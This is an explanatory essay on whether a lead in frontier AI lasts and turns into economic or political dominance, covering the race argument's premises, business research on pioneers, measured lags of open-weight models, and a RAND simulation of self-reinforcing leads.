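# First-mover advantage in advanced AI and the pressure against self-restraint

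## The argument and its premises

First-mover advantage is the gain from reaching a capability before rivals do. It can last a few months, as when a company sells a new product before imitations arrive, or it can last decades. Many of the people who build and govern artificial intelligence (AI) expect a lead in AI to bring a lasting advantage. They say that whoever leads in the most capable AI will set economic and political terms for everyone else, so they must not slow down. A good number of them hold this view even though they also think that AI could cause a catastrophe.

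### How developers make frontier AI, and who leads

"Frontier AI" means the most capable AI models at a given time, and the work of building their successors. A model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training. Typically the developer has the model predict vast amounts of text, then has it attempt tasks and strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Training and running models takes compute, meaning chips and computing time. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes deep learning, the method behind these models, as a way of turning ever more data and computing power into steadily better performance. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the "scaling laws" linking computing power to general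 capability have held for over a decade. Disputes about who leads in AI therefore often turn to who has the chips.

A follower, meaning a company or state trying to catch up with the leader, has cheaper options than repeating all of this work. One is distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies of distilling American models on a huge scale, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that distillation is "a polite scientific word for steal", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. Followers can also start from open-weight models, whose published weights anyone can download, run and modify.

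Recursive self-improvement could work in the leader's favour instead. The term means AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that this had begun across the industry and was the main reason progress had sped up so sharply since the summer. Many researchers expect it to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people can, and then perhaps quickly to superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best human experts in nearly every field.

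As of December 2026, the United States leads in AI and China is second. The strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best open-weight models are Chinese. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the technology writer Alberto judged that Anthropic and OpenAI were so far ahead that the others would struggle to catch up. Descriptions of the size of the American lead vary with the speaker and their purpose. President Donald Trump says that the country leads "by a lot", while officials in Washington worry about Chinese open-weight models that The Straits Times describes as "nearly as powerful" and that are far cheaper to use.

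### Five premises and a conclusion

Laid out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. A lead in frontier AI lasts, or even widens.
2. A lasting lead gives the leader economic power over others.
3. It may give the leader military and political power too.
4. Rivals who believe this prefer to race, even at a risk that they all fear.
5. None of them can rely on the others' promises to hold back.

Conclusion: the companies and states at the front abandon self-restraint.

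Racing here means developing advanced AI as fast as possible, and accepting more danger to do so, because a rival might get there first. Premises 1 to 3 are about the technology and what it brings to whoever has it, while 4 and 5 are about how people behave.

Premise 2 depends heavily on premise 1, because if imitators erase a lead within months, the leader gets little more than some months of extra profit. Premise 3 may depend on it less. If the power came fast enough, a state could in principle use even a short lead to win what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a superiority great enough to achieve complete world domination. A milder political prize is the chance to write the rules. Anthropic has argued that the political systems in which the most advanced AI is created will shape the norms for how everyone develops and uses it.

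Premise 5 is easy to overlook, but the argument fails without it. Rivals who all fear the same disaster could agree to slow down without any of them losing their place, if they could trust one another. Political scientists call this obstacle a commitment problem, in which a bargain that would benefit both sides fails because one of them will later have reason to break it.

### What holding back can mean

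Self-restraint means choosing to go slower, spend more on safety or withhold a capability when going faster is possible. Some of these choices require a developer to give up much more than others.

The most drastic form of self-restraint is a pause, in which developers stop training more capable models. A less drastic form is pacing, in which development continues below its maximum speed. Amodei, who proposed pacing in September 2026, describes it as giving companies enough time to align their models (make the models' goals match what people intend) and build in safeguards, with outsiders confirming that they have done so. A developer can also keep its schedule but move staff and compute from capability research to safety research. Or it can finish a model and withhold it from the public, which costs revenue but still lets the developer use the model internally, including to build the next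 one. Finally, a developer can give outsiders access to evaluate its work. Amodei proposes a team of evaluators with access like an employee's, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee.

Only some of these forms of restraint let a rival gain time. Pausing and pacing clearly do, and so does safety spending if the staff and chips would otherwise have been used to improve capabilities. Inspection mostly reduces secrecy. A company can let evaluators inspect its work and still develop at full speed, so the pressure in premises 4 and 5 should be strongest against a pause and weakest against an audit.

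### The argument in its holders' words

Trump has given the shortest version of the argument. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," he said at the White House on 29 September 2026, adding that there would be a winner and a loser and "probably" no second place, the news agency IANS reported. That same day he signed an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official government usage, so the remark is about AI in general, not superintelligence in the researchers' sense. Rendall and colleagues note that he had made the same remark two weeks earlier using the term "AI". In October, when he announced a task force to keep the country in the lead, he called the technology "bigger than the Industrial Revolution", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

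Trump had stated the practical conclusion by 26 September, in remarks from an Al Jazeera report that appears in ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and would not work with China on AI: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." In the same remarks he likened the fears about AI to a series of "hoaxes". That makes his version simpler than the five-premise one, because someone who thinks the danger is imaginary has nothing to weigh against winning, and premise 4 matters less. Even so, three days later Trump signed a White House accord in which AI companies promise safeguards and outside audits.

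Bessent relied on premises 3 and 5. On 8 September he said that if China "were to pull away from us on AI, then nothing else would matter," including the American defence budget. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* also quotes his conclusion: "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause." This goes further than premise 5, because it rules out Chinese restraint altogether rather than saying that a Chinese promise would be hard to trust. The Straits Times reported that the comments seemed to be aimed at Americans who object to large data centres near their homes, so they may not be the best evidence of what the government has concluded in private.

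Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a Chinese think tank, has used the same reasoning. He said that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance", and gave this as the reason why China is so committed to pushing ahead, NDTV Profit reported. Gao does not speak for the Chinese government, but each speaker treats the other country's ambition as the reason for his own country's speed.

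Amodei has made the most detailed case for premises 2 and 3. In June 2026 he asked readers to imagine powerful AI as a country of 100 million geniuses in a data centre. Ten million could work on military strategy, ten million on making drones, ten million on weapons research, and similar numbers on intelligence and science. Amodei concluded that AI is likely to become the dominant source of military and economic power for any nation, and that facing such a country from even three years behind could be like sending medieval swordsmen against Second World War Marines. His thought experiment assumes that factories, fuel and raw materials would keep up with the AI's planning and research.

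In November, Amodei drew the political conclusion that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). He offered this as a reason against a pause, but the essay argues for pacing. He therefore holds something close to premises 1 to 3 but rejects the argument's conclusion.

He reaches this conclusion by assuming that a comfortable lead gives a country time to be cautious, and he wants export controls on chips to preserve that lead. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology, he said that if the two countries were neck and neck, it would be rational for both to keep pushing, given the economic and military value at stake. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner had written in 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that every month of lead would matter for safety because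 a tight race would force both sides to abandon caution.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that this asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. Both could happen if chip controls slowed China more than pacing slowed the United States. But China would also have to not try harder as it saw the gap grow, and Gao's remark is a reason to doubt that.

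### Companies and states

These statements describe two different contests. One is between companies, which compete for customers, investment and talent. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes a handful of firms racing for market share and investors' cash, and points out that the firm whose head was calling for a slower pace was winning at the time and preparing to go public. Amodei has written that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom, and Quartz reports that he calls the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap".

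Competition for talent can also encourage self-restraint. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice and tell its rivals so, the rivals become much more interested in that practice. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

States compete for security and for rank among the powers. This difference from companies matters most for premise 5. A company that fears its rivals will cheat can ask its government to bind them all by law, at least within one country, but no authority can do the same for the United States and China. A company that loses may go bankrupt, whereas a state that loses may, if premise 3 is right, have to take orders from the winner.

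In practice, companies use the states' version of the argument. "Whoever ends up winning ends up building the AI rails for the world," OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said in March 2025. Axios, which hosted him, found that the call to beat China was coming largely from inside the industry (*AI's global race in the dark*, 2025). Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has written that it is important to speed up American innovation and slow down geopolitical rivals. The argument may still be true, but some of its loudest proponents would profit if governments believed it.

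### Why belief is enough

Rivals can have reason to race even if premises 1 to 3 are false, as long as they find them likely enough. Suppose a government sees only a one-in-five chance that the first country to reach superintelligence could dictate terms to the rest. It puts the harm of being dictated to at 100 units, and is certain that it will come second if it stands aside and won't if it races. The expected loss from standing aside is 0.2 × 100 = 20 units, so the government will accept up to 20 units of added danger to avoid it. The numbers are invented, but the calculation is the same whether or not the one-in-five estimate is correct. If the imagined harm doubles, so does the danger the government will accept.

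Rendall and colleagues argue, about states in general, that the mere possibility that superintelligence would let someone take over the world could set off an arms race. The New Indian Express reports a similar result from a mathematical model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which two players decide whether to race or pause. The larger the winner's advantage, the fewer the situations in which it is rational for both to agree to anything. Statements like Trump's and Bessent's imply the largest possible advantage. If rivals take them seriously, a deal becomes harder to reach even if nobody ever gains that advantage.

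The details of this belief deserve more scrutiny than they usually get. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but he asks what the country is supposed to lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a marginal advantage in one model turns into military domination. He finds that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Rendall and colleagues see no sign yet that China is determined to race to superintelligence, and they worry that American policy, which is premised on such a race, could provoke one. Mistakes like these would be hard to correct, because a government cannot count a rival's AI capabilities as easily as its planes and missiles, and two governments looking at the same models may honestly disagree about who is ahead.

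## Whether a lead in AI lasts

The first premise is that a lead in frontier AI lasts or widens. Management and marketing scholars have argued for decades about a closely related question, whether the first company to sell a new kind of product keeps the market it opened.

### What being first is worth in business

*First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) reviewed the research of the time and found three main ways a pioneer gains. The pioneer may keep a lead in technology, through patents or because its costs fall as it gains experience. It may buy up scarce assets, such as raw materials or good sites, before its rivals can. Or its customers may stay because switching brands would be expensive or inconvenient.

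They also listed ways pioneers lose. Imitators can copy a product for less than it cost to invent, which economists call free-riding. Latecomers can wait while the pioneer pays to find out whether the technology works and who will buy it. When technology or tastes change, a pioneer with money invested in the old product may respond slowly, known as incumbent inertia. According to UCLA Anderson Review, researchers had largely dismissed such disadvantages until then.

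In *Pioneer Advantage*, Golder and Tellis (1993) examined how market pioneers had fared. Earlier studies had put pioneers' average market share at about 30%, but they used databases of surviving companies and relied on those companies to report whether they had been pioneers. In one database, 52% said they had. Golder and Tellis instead used old publications to identify the first company to sell a product in each of 36 categories, from cameras to video games. They found that 47% of these pioneers had failed and only 11% still led their market. The pioneers' average market share was 10%, counting failures as zero.

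The failure rate for pioneers was 67% in durable goods, such as microwave ovens, and 28% in other categories. Golder and Tellis attribute the difference to faster technological change in durables. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage*, which also covers 36 categories, found that pioneers do worse where later entrants have better technology to build on and where buyers care most about quality. Both conditions seem to hold for AI models.

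Golder and Tellis found that "early leaders", the companies with the largest share when a market starts to grow quickly, did far better than pioneers. 8% of early leaders had failed, and 53% still led their markets at the time of the study. On average, they had entered 13 years after the pioneer. Xerox, for example, entered the office copier business when some 30 manufacturers were already in it, though many people think it invented the copier. Golder and Tellis suggest that early leaders succeeded because they saw the opportunity and were willing to invest heavily in it.

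Today's AI companies look more like early leaders than pioneers. Google researchers developed the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and published it in 2017. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) recounts how OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. The 47% failure rate for pioneers therefore probably doesn't apply to the companies now in front. Early leaders have a better record, but it measures market share in products like razors and soft drinks, and may be a poor guide to which company will have the most capable model.

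### Which of these advantages AI companies have

A lasting technological lead is hard to find among the top American AI companies. In November 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Which one led depended on the test. On the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came first at its most expensive setting but tied with its rivals one setting lower, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. On Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers, Google's models held the top three places that month and Fable 5.2 was seventh. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) shows that Anthropic did lead Arena's separate ranking for building web pages.

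AI prices have also fallen. Three years ago, a model about as good as OpenAI's GPT-4 cost around $20 per million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. The same quality now costs about $0.40, according to figures from Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, in Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. Prices for the most advanced models have fallen much less. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 at a fifth below the price of its previous model, and OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6.2 Astra. A company would have little reason to cut the price of its best product if its customers could not leave.

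Customers seem able to switch AI providers. The law professors Arbel and Tokson find few network effects in AI, meaning that a model does not become much more useful to one customer because others use it. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models, Chinese models' share of business users' tokens rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. OpenRouter exists to make switching easy, so its users surely switch more readily than most customers, but cheaper models are tempting anywhere. Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reports that in July 2026 an average task in Artificial Analysis's tests cost $2.75 with Anthropic's Fable, $0.95 with Moonshot's Kimi K3 and $0.04 with DeepSeek's best model.

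Spending has shifted to open-weight models more slowly than token use has. From May to September 2025, companies selling closed models, whose weights are private, took 96% of what OpenRouter's customers spent on models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Most of the surge in use of Chinese models came later, but open-weight models were already handling nearly a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025, Business Standard reports. Many customers apparently use a cheap model for routine work and pay for the best one for hard work. A lead of a few months can therefore be worth a great deal of money while it lasts.

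That money might also help to extend the lead. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) makes two points here: revenue pays for further investment, and developers of closed models may be able to train them continually on feedback from users, which developers of open-weight models rarely see. The second would be a network effect of sorts, since each user would make the model a little better for the rest. (The research organisation RAND has modelled a feedback of this general kind for whole economies.)

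The theory of scarce assets fits AI companies best when the asset is compute. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and considers this a more durable advantage than its research lead of a few months. Even a model that anyone can download takes a lot of hardware to run. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla's suggested set-up for Kimi K3 uses 64 or more AI chips, so most people who are free to use the model lack the hardware to run it.

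Arbel and Tokson doubt that leads in AI models last, but they accept that some technological leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips. Both require enormous capital, specialised factories and practical skill that workers learn on the job and can't easily write down. So a lead in chips could outlast many generations of models.

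### How a lead leaks

Knowledge of how to make a good model is harder to keep from rivals. Developers publish some of it, as Google did with the transformer. It also moves in both directions between the United States and China. DeepSeek built small versions of its R1 model on Llama, an open-weight model from Meta, and Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had made R1.

To distil a leader's model, a follower only needs to be able to query it. Anthropic has documented more than 16 million exchanges, through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in what it describes as campaigns by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It is less clear how much of the followers' progress came from distillation. Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* reports that some experts doubt the White House's claim that Moonshot built Kimi K3 by distilling Fable. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz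 thinks that distillation clearly contributed but was nowhere near the whole explanation. He attributes many of the model's gains to its size, which at 2.8 trillion weights is larger than that of any earlier open model. This affects how long a lead can last, because a follower that can only copy will find it hard to surpass the model it copies, while one that trains huge models of its own might overtake the leader.

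Researchers who change employers also take with them knowledge of which ideas worked and, perhaps as usefully, which expensive ones failed. Arbel and Tokson count such moves among the main ways knowledge spreads, although their effect is hard to measure.

Theft could close a gap much faster. A model's weights are a file, and Kimi K3's, at about 1.56 terabytes, would fit on an ordinary hard drive. Whoever stole the leader's weights would have its capability at once, without repeating the training. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal most of it overnight, and warns that the companies are not on course to secure themselves against a determined state. A thief would still need chips to run the model, and many more to run it at the leader's scale.

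Rivals can also make the same discovery independently, especially once they know it is possible. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasons at length before it answers. The company kept its methods secret, but the release showed that the approach worked, which until then had been speculation, and competitors turned their efforts to it. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which could do much the same. This is the latecomer's advantage that Lieberman and Montgomery described, since OpenAI's rivals learned that the approach worked without paying to find out.

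At the frontier the delay can be even shorter. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen" (November 2026) that Anthropic released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP on 23 November 2026, and that OpenAI released its own the same day. The problem is an algebraic version of P ≠ NP, the most famous question in theoretical computer science, and had been open since the late 1970s. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers, grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

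The problem had been open for more than 40 years, yet OpenAI's proof came within a day of Anthropic's. OpenAI may have had its proof ready, or it may have needed only hours to find one after seeing Anthropic's announcement. Either way, Anthropic did not have this ability to itself for long, if it ever did. But these are the two strongest American developers, so the episode is not evidence that companies further behind could have done the same.

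Several of these leaks depend on the leader showing its work to somebody. If a developer publishes nothing and sells no access, its rivals can catch up only through theft, hiring its staff and their own research. Anthropic does this to a small extent with Claude Mythos 5.2, a version of Fable with fewer safeguards that is available mainly to organisations it has vetted. But it sells Fable itself to the public, and a company with investors to satisfy can hardly keep all its best products off the market, so the need for revenue is one reason leads in AI leak.

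### How large the gaps are

The gap between American and Chinese models is different from the gap between closed and open-weight models, though people often treat them as the same. They overlap because the best closed models are American and the best open-weight models are Chinese. But American open-weight models also trail the best closed models, and by more than Chinese open-weight models do.

Measuring how far a follower lags requires a set of tests and a rule for when it has caught up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open-weight model's score on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the leader, Fable 5.2, stood at 368. The gap was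 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It has grown by a day every day since, and will drop again when a stronger open-weight model appears.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. To allow for chance, it recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the test results, and counts a follower as level with an older leading model if the follower scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. This rule is generous to followers, and the average lag for the first five months of 2026 rises from four months to six if the follower's main estimate must be higher than the leader's.

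*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), rates GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December. CAISI used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates task difficulty and model ability together. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead fits curves to data from METR, an independent evaluator, on how long a task models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open models, so it has a stake in the answer, but its estimate is close to Epoch's. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports a separate estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) for leading Chinese open-weight models.

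| Measured by | Follower | Period | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese, open-weight) | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo (American, open-weight) | 3 December 2026 | 177 days |
| Mozilla | Open-weight models | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| UK AISI, in NDTV | Leading Chinese open-weight models | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (Chinese, open-weight) | June 2026 | About 6 months; about 4 in hacking |
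| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models | January to May 2026 | 4 months; 6 on the stricter rule |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro (Chinese, open-weight) | April 2026 | About 8 months |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of tests. Developers can tune a model to public tests, and followers seem to do so more. On a public set of software problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On a private CAISI test, in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Epoch gives this as one reason its own figure may be too low. Another is that the leading companies don't always release their best models, so nobody outside can test them.

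Analysts also disagree about the trend. CAISI found in spring 2026 that Chinese models were falling further behind, while Artificial Analysis's index showed a roughly constant gap, as The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out. UK AISI's figure of four to seven months is down from six to ten for most of 2025, while Epoch's figure of four months is up slightly from an average of three between January 2023 and October 2025. Mozilla's chart shows the gap in test scores shrinking from eight percentage points in January 2024 to almost nothing in February 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, then widening to about three.

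These figures support a weaker version of premise 1. Followers match any particular model within about three to ten months, but the leading closed models have stayed ahead for three years because their developers kept making better ones before or soon after rivals caught up. This kind of lead discourages self-restraint, since a developer that stopped improving its models could expect to lose its place within a year, and possibly within a few months, unless its rivals slowed down as well.

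An average can also hide a much larger gap in one ability. Mowshowitz's median guess had put Kimi K3 only six months behind overall. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* tested whether the model could turn 41 real flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 earned 32% of the possible points, while the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models ran code of their own choosing, the most serious kind of break-in, in 20 of the 41 cases, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

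### What happens when AI speeds up its own development

Mowshowitz added that Kimi K3 was fewer months behind than its predecessors, "but the months are denser now." If the leader's capability doubles every *D* months and the follower takes the same path *L* months later, the leader's capability is 2^(L/D) times the follower's. This ratio can therefore grow even as *L* shrinks, if *D* shrinks proportionally faster.

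METR measures capability as the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes half the time. In early 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling about every 7 months. By November 2026, in "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure", it put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. For a follower that stays exactly six months behind, the ratios are:

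- at the older pace, 2^(6/7) ≈ 1.8
- at the newer pace, 2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2

The follower's lag has not changed, but the leader can now manage tasks 3.2 times as long as the follower's, up from 1.8. To bring the ratio back to 1.8, the follower would have to cut its lag to about three months, which is roughly the lag Raschka finds for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The two measures are different, so the match is limited evidence, but it suggests that some of the catching up since 2025 may only have kept the ratio steady.

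Mozilla's data are more favorable to followers. On its curves, task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. Open models lag by 4.4 months, which puts the task length of closed models at 1.74 times that of open ones. If both trends held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. METR's newer figure makes this look doubtful, because the best models are now improving faster than either of Mozilla's curves.

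Recursive self-improvement could widen a lead in two ways. If AI research done by AI keeps shortening the doubling time, the ratio grows even when the lag in months stays the same. The lag itself could also grow if the leader gets more research out of its AI than the follower does. A developer with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. The speedup is smaller than the compute advantage because researchers often have to wait for one another's results. The company could also keep its research model in-house, where nobody could distill it.

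Arbel and Tokson doubt that this will happen. They expect diminishing returns, as in most technologies, and think the limits will be hardware, industrial capacity and electricity, where China may have the advantage. They also expect followers to start improving their own models in the same way and soon catch up, unless the returns are exponential. METR's measurements have shown no slowdown since they wrote in May 2026, but a few months of fast progress can't settle how far the process can go, which is what they question. If progress did level off, the ratio between leader and follower would shrink. At a doubling time of two years, the same six-month lag would be a ratio of only 1.2. The leader would have lost most of a large advantage, and the lasting effects would depend on what it had done before then.

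These ratios do not measure power. METR's tasks are mostly about software, and a model that can handle tasks 3.2 times as long does not make its owner 3.2 times as rich or as strong. Mozilla finds that open and closed models can both do tasks of under eight hours, so a customer with two hours' work gets no benefit from the leading model's ability to handle longer tasks. But for an attacker who needs full control of a computer, a modest lag can mean no successes instead of 20. The work a country gets out of AI also depends on how many copies it can run, so with enough chips, the owner of the second-best model might get more done than the owner of the best.

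## How a lead could become lasting economic dominance

The argument's second premise is that a lasting lead in AI gives the leader economic power over others. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) raises the possibility of a second "Great Divergence", after the one in which the first industrial countries grew far richer than everyone else, and describes the Trump administration's efforts to secure American dominance. But being richer or further ahead amounts to dominance only if others can't catch up. With most technologies they have caught up, so the premise needs some reason why they would fail to this time.

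### A lead that feeds on itself

In the RAND study *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Tobias Sytsma (2026) used a mathematical model to look for such a reason. The title is his term for a lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore economic balance in time to matter.

The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, which could be alliances or single countries. Each makes one all-purpose product from capital, human workers and AI. Sytsma tracks three gaps between them:

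- *x*, the technology gap: how productive each unit of labour is
- *z*, the deployment gap: how much AI labour is at work across the economy
- *h*, the hardware gap: how much AI the chips, data centres and power supply can run

Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio. Zero means that the blocs are level, 0.69 that the leader has twice as much as the follower, and 1.39 that it has four times as much. The gaps change over time at these yearly rates:

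- d*x*/d*t* = φ + λ₁*x* + β × (the smaller of *z* and *h*)
- d*z*/d*t* = ξ + ρ*x* + λ₂*z* − τ × (*z* − *h*, if *z* is larger)
- d*h*/d*t* = ψ + μ*y* + λ₃*h*

The first term in each equation (φ, ξ or ψ) is the leader's head start, which lasts between 3 and 24 months and then fades. The λ terms describe how a gap changes if nothing else acts on it. If λ is negative, the gap shrinks as the follower imitates and invests. At −0.14, for example, it halves about every five years. If λ is positive, the gap widens by itself.

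The other terms link the gaps to one another. Better technology leads businesses to deploy more AI (ρ), and running AI at scale produces data and experience that improve the technology (β). A bloc learns only from AI it has the hardware to run, so the technology equation uses the smaller of *z* and *h*. A shortage of hardware also slows deployment (τ), and a richer bloc can buy more hardware (μ). The income gap, *y*, equals *x* + *z* if hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly. If investment responds slowly, *y* starts at 70% of that sum and approaches the full sum over time.

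A lead can reinforce itself through three feedback loops. First, AI can improve AI, in which case λ₁ is positive and the technology gap grows on its own. Second, the leader can learn from deploying AI, which improves the technology and leads to more deployment. Third, the leader can spend its income on hardware, which lets it run more AI, learn more from it and earn more.

Whether the gaps grow depends on whether these loops are faster than the follower's catching up. If hardware is plentiful and the head start is over, the gaps grow when λ₁ + λ₂ is positive, or when

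βρ > λ₁λ₂

The left side is the strength of the loop between deployment and learning. If both λs are negative, the right side is the combined strength of the forces that close the gaps. In one of Sytsma's examples, the technology and deployment gaps would each shrink at a rate of 0.2 a year on their own, so λ₁λ₂ is 0.04. But β and ρ are both 0.9, so βρ is 0.81 and the leader pulls away. In another example, which he calls a "scaling wall", λ₁λ₂ is 0.0625 and βρ is only 0.005, so the lead fades. A leader can therefore pull away even while rivals keep copying its technology, if it learns from using AI faster than they learn by copying.

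When hardware is scarce and investment is quick, the corresponding condition is βμ > λ₁(λ₃ + μ). The shortage slows the leader at first. But if the leader puts enough of its extra income into chips and data centres, the shortage eventually holds back the follower, which cannot afford to match that investment.

### What the simulations show

Nobody has measured most of these quantities, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges 4,000 times and simulated 20 years for each draw. He focused especially on runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. Two blocs that start with equal incomes would reach that ratio if one grew about 26 percentage points a year faster for all 20 years. At that ratio, a leader that spent a tenth of its income on hardware would be spending ten times the follower's entire output every year.

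| Head start | Investment | Gaps close | Gaps grow, but income gap under 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
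| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

The gaps close in about 20% of runs, however long the head start. A longer head start mostly makes the hundredfold outcome more common. In the runs between these two outcomes, the leader's income after 20 years is on average only 1.3 times the follower's.

AI that improves AI was present in 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. Of the 82 runs without it, the loop between income and hardware drove 80, and the loop between deployment and learning drove two. Pure deployment loops are rare because a shortage of hardware soon limits the growth of deployment. In a shorter essay, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma puts the median time to a hundredfold gap at about 10 years with self-improving AI and 14.5 years without it. The fastest runs took about three years.

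These percentages are shares of the assumptions Sytsma sampled, not probabilities, and he does not offer them as forecasts. The ranges he chose explain much of the result. He drew λ₁ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62% of the runs assumed self-improving AI (a positive λ₁), which in this model is enough to make the gaps grow regardless of the other values.

The ranges for β and ρ also favour the leader. Each runs from 0 to 1, so their product averages 0.25, while λ₁λ₂ can't exceed 0.11 when both are negative. Sytsma acknowledges that neither β nor ρ has an empirical precedent. A sceptic who thinks AI learns little from deployment could choose lower ranges and get far more runs in which the follower catches up.

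He did calculate the upper limit of λ₁, by assuming that automating AI research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for technology in general, and that a quarter of the leader's gain stays out of the follower's reach. The last assumption restates premise 1 as a single number, and the measured lags between AI models do not show whether it is correct.

It is also uncertain whether AI research can keep speeding itself up. In the economic model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), growth eventually slows unless AI improves in both capability and efficiency. AI must become capable of more research tasks, or the tasks left to people will hold up the rest. It must also become more efficient, so that the same chips can run more AI researchers.

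Sytsma's equations set no upper limit, which matters most in the fastest runs. With λ₁ at 0.5 and nothing else at work, the ratio of the leader's technology to the follower's is squared every 1.4 years, going from 2 to 4, then 16, then 256. No real economy could keep that up for long. In practice, a follower that is far behind also has more to copy, but the equations don't make catching up easier as the gap widens. Sytsma notes that adding this effect would let more followers catch up and turn endless divergence into a very large but finite gap.

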